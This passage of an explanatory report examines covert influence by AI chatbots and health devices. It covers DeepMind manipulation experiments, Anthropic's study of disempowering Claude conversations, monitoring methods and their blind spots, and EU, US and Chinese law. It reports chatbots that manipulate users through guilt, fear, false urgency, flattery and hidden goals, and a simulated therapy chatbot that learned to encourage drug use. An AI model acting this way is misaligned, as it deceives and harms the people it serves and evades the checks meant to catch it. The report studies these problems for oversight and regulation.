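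| Subject | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Both chatbots clearly beat the cards on policy and investments, but on health only the chatbot told to manipulate did. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted supplement, the chatbot given only a hidden goal strengthened their preference less often than the cards did. Neither health chatbot made people reliably more willing to spend their bonus on a trial of the supplement or to consult a health adviser. In the investment studies, 60% to 62% of people who chatted staked extra money on their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who saw the cards.

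*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own summary, reports that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. The chatbot told to manipulate switched a larger share of people on health than on policy. Safety training may also have made the model dull to talk to about health, since participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable. The result is therefore weak evidence that people are harder to manipulate about their health. It is also of little use for predicting how AI would influence someone deciding whether to stop taking an antidepressant, who has more at stake than a preference between two made-up pills.

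The studies measure only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, because the cards were slanted too. They also included no proper awareness check. The closest was a question that asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the chatbot had given a "balanced and objective perspective". All the chatbots were promoting one side, yet the average rating was between 3.5 and 3.7 for policy and investments, on the "balanced" side of the midpoint, and about 2.5 for health. Perhaps more people noticed that the health chatbot was one-sided, or perhaps they rated it lower because they disliked it generally.

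Responses also differed between countries, most often between India and the other two. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or agree to a further step on health and policy, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. This comparison pooled the chatbot and card conditions, so the differences may reflect responses to the whole exercise rather than to AI. They are still a reason not to assume that test results from one country apply to another.

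### Attempts and successes

Google DeepMind's researchers distinguish how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) from how often people change their beliefs or behaviour (efficacy). They measured propensity by counting uses of eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and pressure to conform.

The chatbot told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies. The chatbot given only a hidden goal, with no instruction to manipulate, did so in 8.8%. Of the people who talked to the chatbot told to manipulate, 49% switched sides, compared with 46% for the other chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

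Some tactics may have backfired. People's views tended to change less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it attacked an opposing group or cast doubt on other sources of information. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* presents these as exploratory correlations. The researchers did not assign tactics at random, so the model might have used guilt more when a user was already resisting.

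A developer that counted only manipulative tactics would miss a chatbot that changes people's views by politely presenting a selective set of facts. If the developer instead measured only changes of mind, it would count good arguments as manipulation.

Counting tactics is also imprecise. The language model that counted them was 94.8% accurate on clear examples but only 57.3% on difficult ones. On a small sample of hard cases, its agreement with human experts was 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The exact rates are therefore doubtful, though the gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is wide.

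In these laboratory studies, each conversation was a single text session between strangers about a subject the researchers had chosen. The studies could not show what happens after months of daily use, or whether a chatbot with a record of someone's past would find a weakness that one without that record would miss. King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

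### Anthropic's analysis of real conversations

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, analyses about 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looks for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their values.

A chatbot might confirm a user's belief that relatives are spying on them, which could distort the user's view of reality. It might call a partner "toxic" and tell the user to leave, which could replace the user's own judgement. Or it might write the entire break-up message, which the user sends unchanged and later regrets.

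The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They call this "actualised" disempowerment. The rates of severe potential in the table come from Anthropic, and the rates of actualised harm come from the paper.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
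| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also includes conversations with moderate potential, so one of its rates can be higher than the rate of severe potential. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on healthcare and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. At the rates in the table, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

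Flattering agreement was the most common way a conversation could distort beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Users had usually asked for the verdict or the script, and Anthropic stresses that they were not passively manipulated. These rates therefore do not measure covert influence. A user who asks for a break-up message knows that the chatbot wrote it but may not notice that the chatbot has taken their side throughout.

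There was also no comparison group. Someone who told Claude about a conspiracy may have believed in it just as firmly the week before, and a friend might also have agreed with them. The actualised cases are more informative, but identifying them depends on users saying something revealing in the same conversation. A person who sent the message, regretted it and never told the chatbot isn't counted, so the paper treats the figures for these cases as a probable minimum.

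### When one model judges another

The 1.5 million conversations were too many for a team to read, and reading them would have raised privacy concerns, so AI models screened them instead. A small version of Claude first discarded conversations that seemed irrelevant, such as technical questions, and kept 110,233. A larger version, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated these as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential in each category.

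In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the first step wrongly discarded about 12% of those the larger model would have rated moderate or severe for some kind of potential or for a risk factor such as vulnerability.

*Who's in Charge?* checks the model's ratings by comparing 350 of them, from 50 conversations, with a person's. The model gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because on the four-level scale a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of "none", "mild" and "moderate".

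When an event is rare, even a low error rate can account for many of the flagged cases. The model flagged roughly 1,140 conversations for severe distortion of reality. If it wrongly flagged one in every 3,000 harmless conversations, about 500 of these would be mistakes, and a check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. Discarding irrelevant conversations first should have reduced such mistakes. But the model can also miss real cases, and if it comes from the same family as the model it is judging, the two might share blind spots. For example, if Claude tends to treat a certain kind of flattery as ordinary politeness, it could do so both when replying and when rating. Having people rate a larger random sample, including conversations discarded in the first step, would help to check this.

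The method also rates each conversation separately. A chatbot that nudged someone slightly every evening for a year could produce 365 conversations rated "mild" or "none". The method also doesn't show what the chatbot would have told a different user who asked the same thing, so it could miss personalised steering when each reply looks reasonable on its own.

### Monitoring after release

Logs let investigators work out what a system did and when. To detect slanted influence, investigators need logs that record the software version, any hidden instructions, the user's settings and the options the system considered but did not show. If a log contains only the phrase a user selected, they can't tell that the software always ranked a blunter phrase sixth. Logs also don't capture what happens off the screen, such as how someone felt or whether they called their sister. Logging may also lead people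 to censor themselves, as Tobias Weinberg did, so a communication aid should record no more than it needs to.

Companies can also compare versions, but a change from one month to the next doesn't show that the software caused it. *Who's in Charge?* covers more than 500,000 conversations on which users left feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued gradually for months, and the researchers could not attribute it to a model. Different people may have been leaving feedback, or the same people may have become more willing to discuss their problems. If a company randomly keeps some users on the old version for a few weeks after each release, it can separate the effect of the software from changes in who uses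 it and how.

Slow drift can still escape detection. Suppose each of ten monthly updates makes a chatbot slightly more flattering and shifts users by 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting one of these shifts would take about 17,400 people per group, so a smaller test would probably miss each one. After ten updates the total shift is 0.3 standard deviations, and comparing the latest version with the original would take only about 175 people per group. Companies therefore need to compare each update with a fixed reference version as well as with last month's. Keeping people on an old version for a year could deny them safety fixes, so it would be better to recruit new volunteers and assign them to the old or the new version for a short trial. This would detect drift in the software, but not an effect that builds up in someone who has used it all year.

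Relatives and clinicians can report rare, severe changes that an average would hide, sometimes before the patient notices anything. A useful report would give the date of the change, the device's version and settings, and any recent changes in medication, so that someone could check it against the log. But like the psychiatric case notes that mention chatbots, such reports can't establish how common a problem is. They are more likely to describe dramatic events than small shifts in opinion, and people who live alone may have no one to notice a change. A wife who sees her husband change a little each month may also not think there is anything to report.

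Google DeepMind and Anthropic both studied their own products, so each had an interest in a reassuring answer. Outside auditors could correct for that interest, but what they can find depends on what they can access. King reports that Google DeepMind is releasing the materials needed to repeat its experiments, and Anthropic has published the instructions it gave to its classifiers. Other researchers can use these on a different chatbot, but they can't check Anthropic's results without the conversations it analyzed.

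An auditor with only a public account can pose as different invented users and compare the replies, but is likely to miss anything that depends on months of stored memories. To run a randomised test on the product itself, the auditor needs the company to switch features on and off for real users who have agreed to take part. The company wouldn't have to hand over private messages. The auditor could choose which outcome to measure, assign the versions at random and collect answers directly from participants, while the company's engineers ran the software.

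## Laws and rules against manipulative AI in health

Even if an auditor shows that a product is steering its users, stopping it still requires a law that forbids the steering. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a law, because Article 5 bans some kinds of manipulation. Most other laws on health chatbots and brain devices cover disclosure, licensing, product safety or privacy, and affect hidden influence only indirectly.

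### The European ban on manipulation

The first proposal for the AI Act would have banned only harmful "subliminal techniques". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban. Lawmakers also extended it to systems that distort behaviour without anyone intending it.

Article 5(1)(a) now applies when all of these conditions hold:

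- Someone markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The harm can be to the user, another person or a group. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

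The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cont
ains the most detailed reading of these conditions. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025, but its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, dates those versions to 29 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

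### Which techniques count

The European Commission interprets "subliminal" broadly. Its examples include images flashed too briefly to register, sounds masked by other sounds, and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that the user misses another. The person may be unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effect on their decisions. On this reading, slanted writing suggestions could count as subliminal even though the user sees every word.

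Manipulative techniques undermine a person's free choice, for example by playing background sound that makes users anxious. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, adds that people may know about a technique and still be unable to resist it, so the ban can also cover open guilt-tripping. The recital also notes that brain interfaces and virtual reality could make manipulation easier because they give more control over what a person perceives.

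The European Commission says the ban can apply even if no human intended to manipulate, despite the word "purposefully". Citing the work of Carroll and colleagues on manipulation, it explains that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data or by gaming human feedback. But the Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider (the company that develops or supplies the system) took appropriate precautions against likely significant harm.

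It is unclear when learned manipulation stops being incidental. In a simulation, a therapy chatbot trained on user approval learned to encourage drug use in a small group of patients, and standard tests did not detect this. A company with such a product could argue that it had run the usual tests and found nothing. A regulator could reply that researchers had warned since 2024 that training on approval can reward this behaviour. No court has yet ruled on such arguments.

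The European Commission accepts that a chatbot may sometimes generate false information without using a deceptive technique, particularly if the provider warned users and built in safeguards. It does not extend this assurance to systems meant for, or used in, sensitive areas such as health.

### When behaviour is materially distorted

A technique materially distorts behaviour when it appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the system might affect one's own behaviour. The last requirement is hard to meet because even the developer of a companion app may not know those effects.

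The Commission borrows a rule from consumer law that requires authorities to show only that a technique is capable of changing decisions, not that it changed anyone's. They can judge this from scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life effects. A randomised test would be strong evidence, but a regulator could act without one.

When a system affects a group, authorities normally consider its effect on an average member. This could hide harm when software treats people differently, as with the simulated therapy chatbot, whose average patient received sound advice. The Commission therefore lets authorities look at specific individuals when manipulation is personalised or mainly affects vulnerable people.

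The ban's focus on behaviour is a more serious limit. The Commission counts forming opinions and beliefs as part of decision-making, which makes the ban easier to apply to cases like slanted autocomplete. But if a device only lowers someone's mood, Article 5 probably doesn't apply until the mood changes what the person does. Similarly, if a man came to care less about his sister after weeks of talking to a chatbot, a regulator would probably have to point to something he did as a result, such as refusing to visit her in hospital.

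### How much harm is significant

The European Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To decide whether harm is significant, authorities consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it lasts and whether it combines with other harm. Encouraging self-harm clearly passes the threshold, while bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't. Psychological harm may build up slowly and be hard to notice at first, and Recital 29 expressly includes harm that accumulates over time.

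Experiments on hidden influence have mostly found small effects, which do not easily meet this test. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. A chatbot that made a million people slightly less willing to apologise would therefore probably be legal. A health chatbot with an equally small average effect could still break the ban if it led a few users to stop taking a drug they needed.

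A provider isn't responsible for harm caused by things it could not have known about. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life. Its contrasting example is a well-being chatbot that exploits a user's weaknesses and encourages excessive exercise without rest or water. If some users could reasonably be expected to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, the ban would apply even though the provider wanted them to be healthy. Precautions such as testing, clear information and user controls count in the provider's favour.

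### Exploiting age or disability

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic position. This ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission explains that these vulnerabilities already reduce people's capacity to make such decisions or protect themselves.

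Several of the Commission's examples involve health and assistance. A therapeutic chatbot could exploit people with mental disabilities by persuading them to buy expensive medical products. An aid that uses emotion recognition to support disabled people in daily life could steer them towards products with unrealistic mental health claims. A robot that assists older people could force them into activities and seriously worsen their mental health. The Commission stresses that the ban applies to such exploitation, not to assistive devices in general.

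A communication aid could fall under this provision if it exploited its user's difficulty in rejecting suggestions. Suppose an aid ranks a sponsor's insurance plan first whenever it suggests replies about money, and a man who types with his eyes accepts because spelling out another answer takes a minute. The case looks strong if he loses his savings, but the harm is probably too small for the provision to apply if the aid just makes him sound more polite than he is. An aid he can't operate at all would not count as exploiting him, because the Commission treats inaccessible design as a different problem.

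Loneliness isn't on the list because the Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so it isn't a specific social or economic situation. Disability means a long-term impairment, which may exclude someone who is distraught for a month after a divorce. Lonely or distraught people can still rely on the general ban on manipulation, but they have to meet its stricter test.

### Treatment and consent

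Psychological treatment often aims to change behaviour in ways the patient doesn't fully understand. Recital 29 therefore protects medical treatment, such as treatment of a mental illness or physical rehabilitation, when it complies with the law and medical standards. It gives explicit consent from the patient or their legal representative as an example of such a standard. The European Commission accepts that a clinician could even use subliminal techniques under these conditions.

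In another of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help users quit smoking. The Commission places it outside the ban because temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the long-term benefit outweighs it. The Commission doesn't say whether the users agreed to the techniques. Most respondents in the French survey on voice-changing devices would probably object, since they rejected hiding a device's purpose from its user even when secrecy made the device work better. Article 5 thus bans harmful covert influence but leaves much well-meant covert influence to medical ethics and other laws.

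### Two hypothetical products

Suppose a psychiatrist prescribes a filter that lets a patient hear their own voice as less anxious while describing a traumatic event. The patient has agreed to let software sometimes alter their voice without their noticing. A second product, a companion app, tries to make users feel guilty or hints at a secret every time they say goodbye. The table applies the Commission's reading to both.

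| Condition | Prescribed voice filter | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Probably subliminal, if the patient can't hear the change | Probably manipulative |
| Material distortion | Doubtful, because it may change mood without changing a decision | Possible, because users stay after deciding to leave |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Doubtful for a few extra messages, more likely if users become dependent |
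| Probable result | Allowed as treatment | Depends on evidence of harm |

If the psychiatrist hides the filter from the patient, it would lose the protection for treatment with consent. Article 5 still might not apply, because the filter probably causes no significant harm. The patient would then have to rely on the ordinary law of medical consent.

In the European Commission's examples, the ban could cover a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent and encourages addiction-like use, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. It would not cover an app that is merely designed to seem human and engaging, if serious harm and unhealthy attachment are unlikely. The ban might or might not cover messages that discourage users from leaving, because the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues were too short to show whether such messages cause dependence.

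A regulator would have an easier case if the users were children. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach for them and specifically mentions human-like systems that foster unhealthy attachment and manipulate how long children use them. For adults, consumer law may be more useful than the AI Act. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices by businesses and does not require significant harm.

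### Reading emotions at work, at school and in a clinic

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers were worried about privacy and about the scientific basis for such systems, since expressions of emotion vary between cultures and even within one person. The European Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic use must involve a medical device with a CE mark, and employers must limit it to what is strictly necessary. Software used to detect burnout or depression among employees remains illegal.

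The exception covers systems that help an autistic student or employee understand other people's emotions. A child could use emotion-reading glasses at school if the glasses were a certified medical device, and the ban wouldn't apply at home. It also doesn't apply to a doctor who uses emotion recognition while examining a patient, or to software that analyses the voices of emergency callers. The ban prohibits a call centre from tracking its operators' anger, but not its customers' anger.

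The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system depends on biometric data, meaning data about the body or its behaviour. Facial expressions, tone of voice, typing rhythm and brain waves count, but the meaning of written words doesn't. A chatbot that detects despair from a user's tone of voice is therefore an emotion recognition system, but one that detects it from what the user writes is not. Systems that only detect pain or tiredness are also excluded, because the Act treats these as physical states rather than emotions.

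These rules limit who may read emotions but do little by themselves to ensure that the readings are fair. Certified glasses that kept labelling faces in pain as calm would still meet the exception because their purpose is medical. The duties for high-risk systems are supposed to address bias and poor accuracy.

### Enforcement and delayed duties

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, states that member states were still choosing national authorities and that practical experience was lacking. Most EU governments that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the list of bans yet.

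To look for gaps, the Commission examined 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. It singled out sexual deepfakes and scams as concerns related to the bans. The incidents came from a database that relies mostly on news reports. Journalists can report on a fake nude image, but news reports are a poor way to find hidden influence because people who have drifted towards a sponsor's opinion have no reason to contact a journalist.

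The law firm Paul, Weiss reports in its memo *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission and regulators in Britain and Ireland opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images, such as those from the chatbot Grok. These cases don't test how authorities would prove covert influence. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, then added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

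The Omnibus also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They were originally to apply from August 2026 for systems listed in Annex III and from August 2027 for products under Annex I. The table shows when each set of rules now applies.

| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Article 5 bans on manipulation and exploitation | 2 February 2025, with enforcement rules from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems listed in Annex III, including emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
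| High-risk AI in products under Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Even after these dates, a company doesn't have to meet the new duties to keep selling a device model that was already on the market, unless its design changes significantly. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where medical device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching duties in the AI Act.

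Which regulator enforces the rules depends on who made the chatbot's underlying model. The European Commission's AI Office generally supervises chatbots whose developer also made the model. National authorities supervise most apps that run on another company's model. Two companion apps could therefore send the same guilt-inducing message when a user says goodbye, yet answer to different regulators.

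### What medical device law adds and misses

Medical device law can require evidence before a product reaches patients. In the EU, it covers software that the manufacturer intends for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. It also covers products that the AI Act may not cover, such as a brain stimulator that responds to two fixed thresholds. The Act generally doesn't count software as AI if it only follows rules written by people.

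The evidence a manufacturer must provide depends on the device's stated purpose. The manufacturer of a stimulator for Parkinson's disease, for example, has to show that it treats the disease safely. The trial of the adaptive stimulator could therefore have missed a subtle change in patients' willingness to take risks.

A general chatbot can fall outside medical device law. The European Commission notes that a chatbot marketed for a specific mental health condition would probably be a medical device. One presented as a well-being tool may not be, even if it has the same conversation with the same depressed user. Most such chatbots aren't on the AI Act's high-risk list either, unless they use emotion recognition. One EU government asked whether they should be added. The Commission replied that the Act's bans may already cover the most harmful ones, and that it would monitor the rest and collect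 evidence before proposing changes.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also looks first at a product's intended use. On 6 November 2025, its Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices based on generative AI, none of which the FDA had authorised at the time. The agency asked the committee to consider a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then versions that people could buy without a prescription or that treated children. The committee can only advise, so the meeting created no new duties for companies.

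Under US law, software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device if they can review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software, and if the software meets several other conditions. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA became more lenient towards some software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. This test protects doctors from advice they can't check. It doesn't cover who paid for the advice, and prosecutors had to use the law against kickbacks when they pursued Practice Fusion over its opioid alert.

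### Chatbot laws in the United States and China

Since 2025, Illinois, California, New York and China have adopted rules for chatbots that offer therapy or companionship. The entry for China describes the December 2025 draft, but the final rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

| Place | Main rules | Who enforces them | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Nobody may offer therapy by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks, but not to conduct therapy or detect clients' emotions | The state's professional regulator, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation | Keeps AI out of therapy |
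| California | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if users could be misled, follow a suicide protocol, and remind known minors to take breaks | Injured users, who can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | Mostly disclosure and crises |
| New York | Companion chatbots must follow a suicide protocol and tell users that they aren't human at the start and every three hours | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Disclosure and crises |
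| China (draft) | No emotional manipulation or designs that aim to make users dependent. Companions must let users leave | The internet regulator and other authorities | Hidden influence and disclosure |

Illinois has the strictest ban, but its scope depends on what counts as therapy. A company that can't advertise an AI therapist there can still offer an AI friend that users talk to about the same problems. The ban also applies to chatbots that never manipulate anyone, so some people may lose access to a helpful program without being able to see a therapist instead.

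California's legislators considered a rule against unpredictable rewards and other methods of increasing engagement, but removed it before passing the law. Neither the final law nor New York's would stop an AI companion from making an adult feel guilty about leaving.

A reminder every three hours also comes too late for some of the effects researchers have measured. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, eight rounds of flattering replies made people less willing to repair a quarrel. A reminder that the chatbot isn't human could do more for someone who has been talking to it all night, especially if they have begun to think it is conscious, but the reminder wouldn't mention that the chatbot agrees with everything they say.

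The Chinese draft deals more directly with the hypothetical companion app. It required companions to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. A regulator can check the first rule by saying goodbye and reading the reply, without having to prove significant harm. The wider ban on emotional manipulation is harder to apply because officials have to decide which emotional appeals are acceptable. The draft's rules protect users from a company's influence, but they also give the state more control over what chatbots say by restricting content that the government considers a threat to national security or social order.

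### Brain data and neurorights

Laws on brain devices have mostly dealt with information from the brain. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought a headset that records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp and sued its US maker, Emotiv, over its storage and use of his data. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to examine whether the device complied with the law. Emotiv argued that users had agreed to its terms, but the court required specific consent for using the data in research.

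Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own laws in 2025. California's law covers information from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system and lets people limit how businesses use it. These laws could make personalised manipulation harder by restricting the data it needs. However, they don't govern how a stimulator affects its user's mood, so a company could keep every recording private and still choose settings that make patients slightly euphoric.

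UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for better regulation of products that may affect behaviour or foster addiction, and advises against non-therapeutic use of the technology in children. Governments don't have to follow it, and a patient can't use it to sue a manufacturer.

Supporters of "neurorights" want new human rights, such as mental privacy and mental integrity. The legal scholar Jan Christoph Bublitz has argued against adopting the proposed list. Existing rights protect privacy, freedom of thought and mental integrity, and critics worry that adding overlapping rights will weaken the old ones or imply that they never covered the brain. The Chilean judgment partly supports this objection, because the court relied on the established right to privacy as well as the new amendment. In the EU, the European Commission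 already treats brain waves as biometric data when software uses them to infer emotions.

The objection is persuasive for brain recordings, which resemble other sensitive health data. It is less persuasive for influence, because courts have rarely had to decide when a machine violates someone's freedom of thought. A new right could prompt them to decide, but so could a detailed statute based on an existing right, and the statute could also specify what a manufacturer has to test. A right to mental integrity wouldn't by itself help a clinic determine whether a patient's new confidence is a benefit or an injury.

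Nita Farahany, the Duke University ethicist, and colleagues have proposed building a duty of loyalty into AI that works with brain interfaces. The idea comes from fiduciary law, which requires a lawyer or trustee to put the client's interests first. Under this duty, a speech implant could not favour a sponsor's product when it completed a sentence, even if the user never noticed and suffered no significant harm. This would close a gap in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which bans manipulative AI only if it causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

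Loyalty is harder to define when a person's wishes conflict. The Dutch patient whose stimulator made him manic had to choose between being able to move and thinking clearly. A device that followed his wishes while he was manic might have left the current high, but overriding them would have required a reason to give his earlier judgement more weight. His doctors switched the stimulation off before asking him to choose. A device with a duty of loyalty would need a similar procedure, agreed with the patient in advance.
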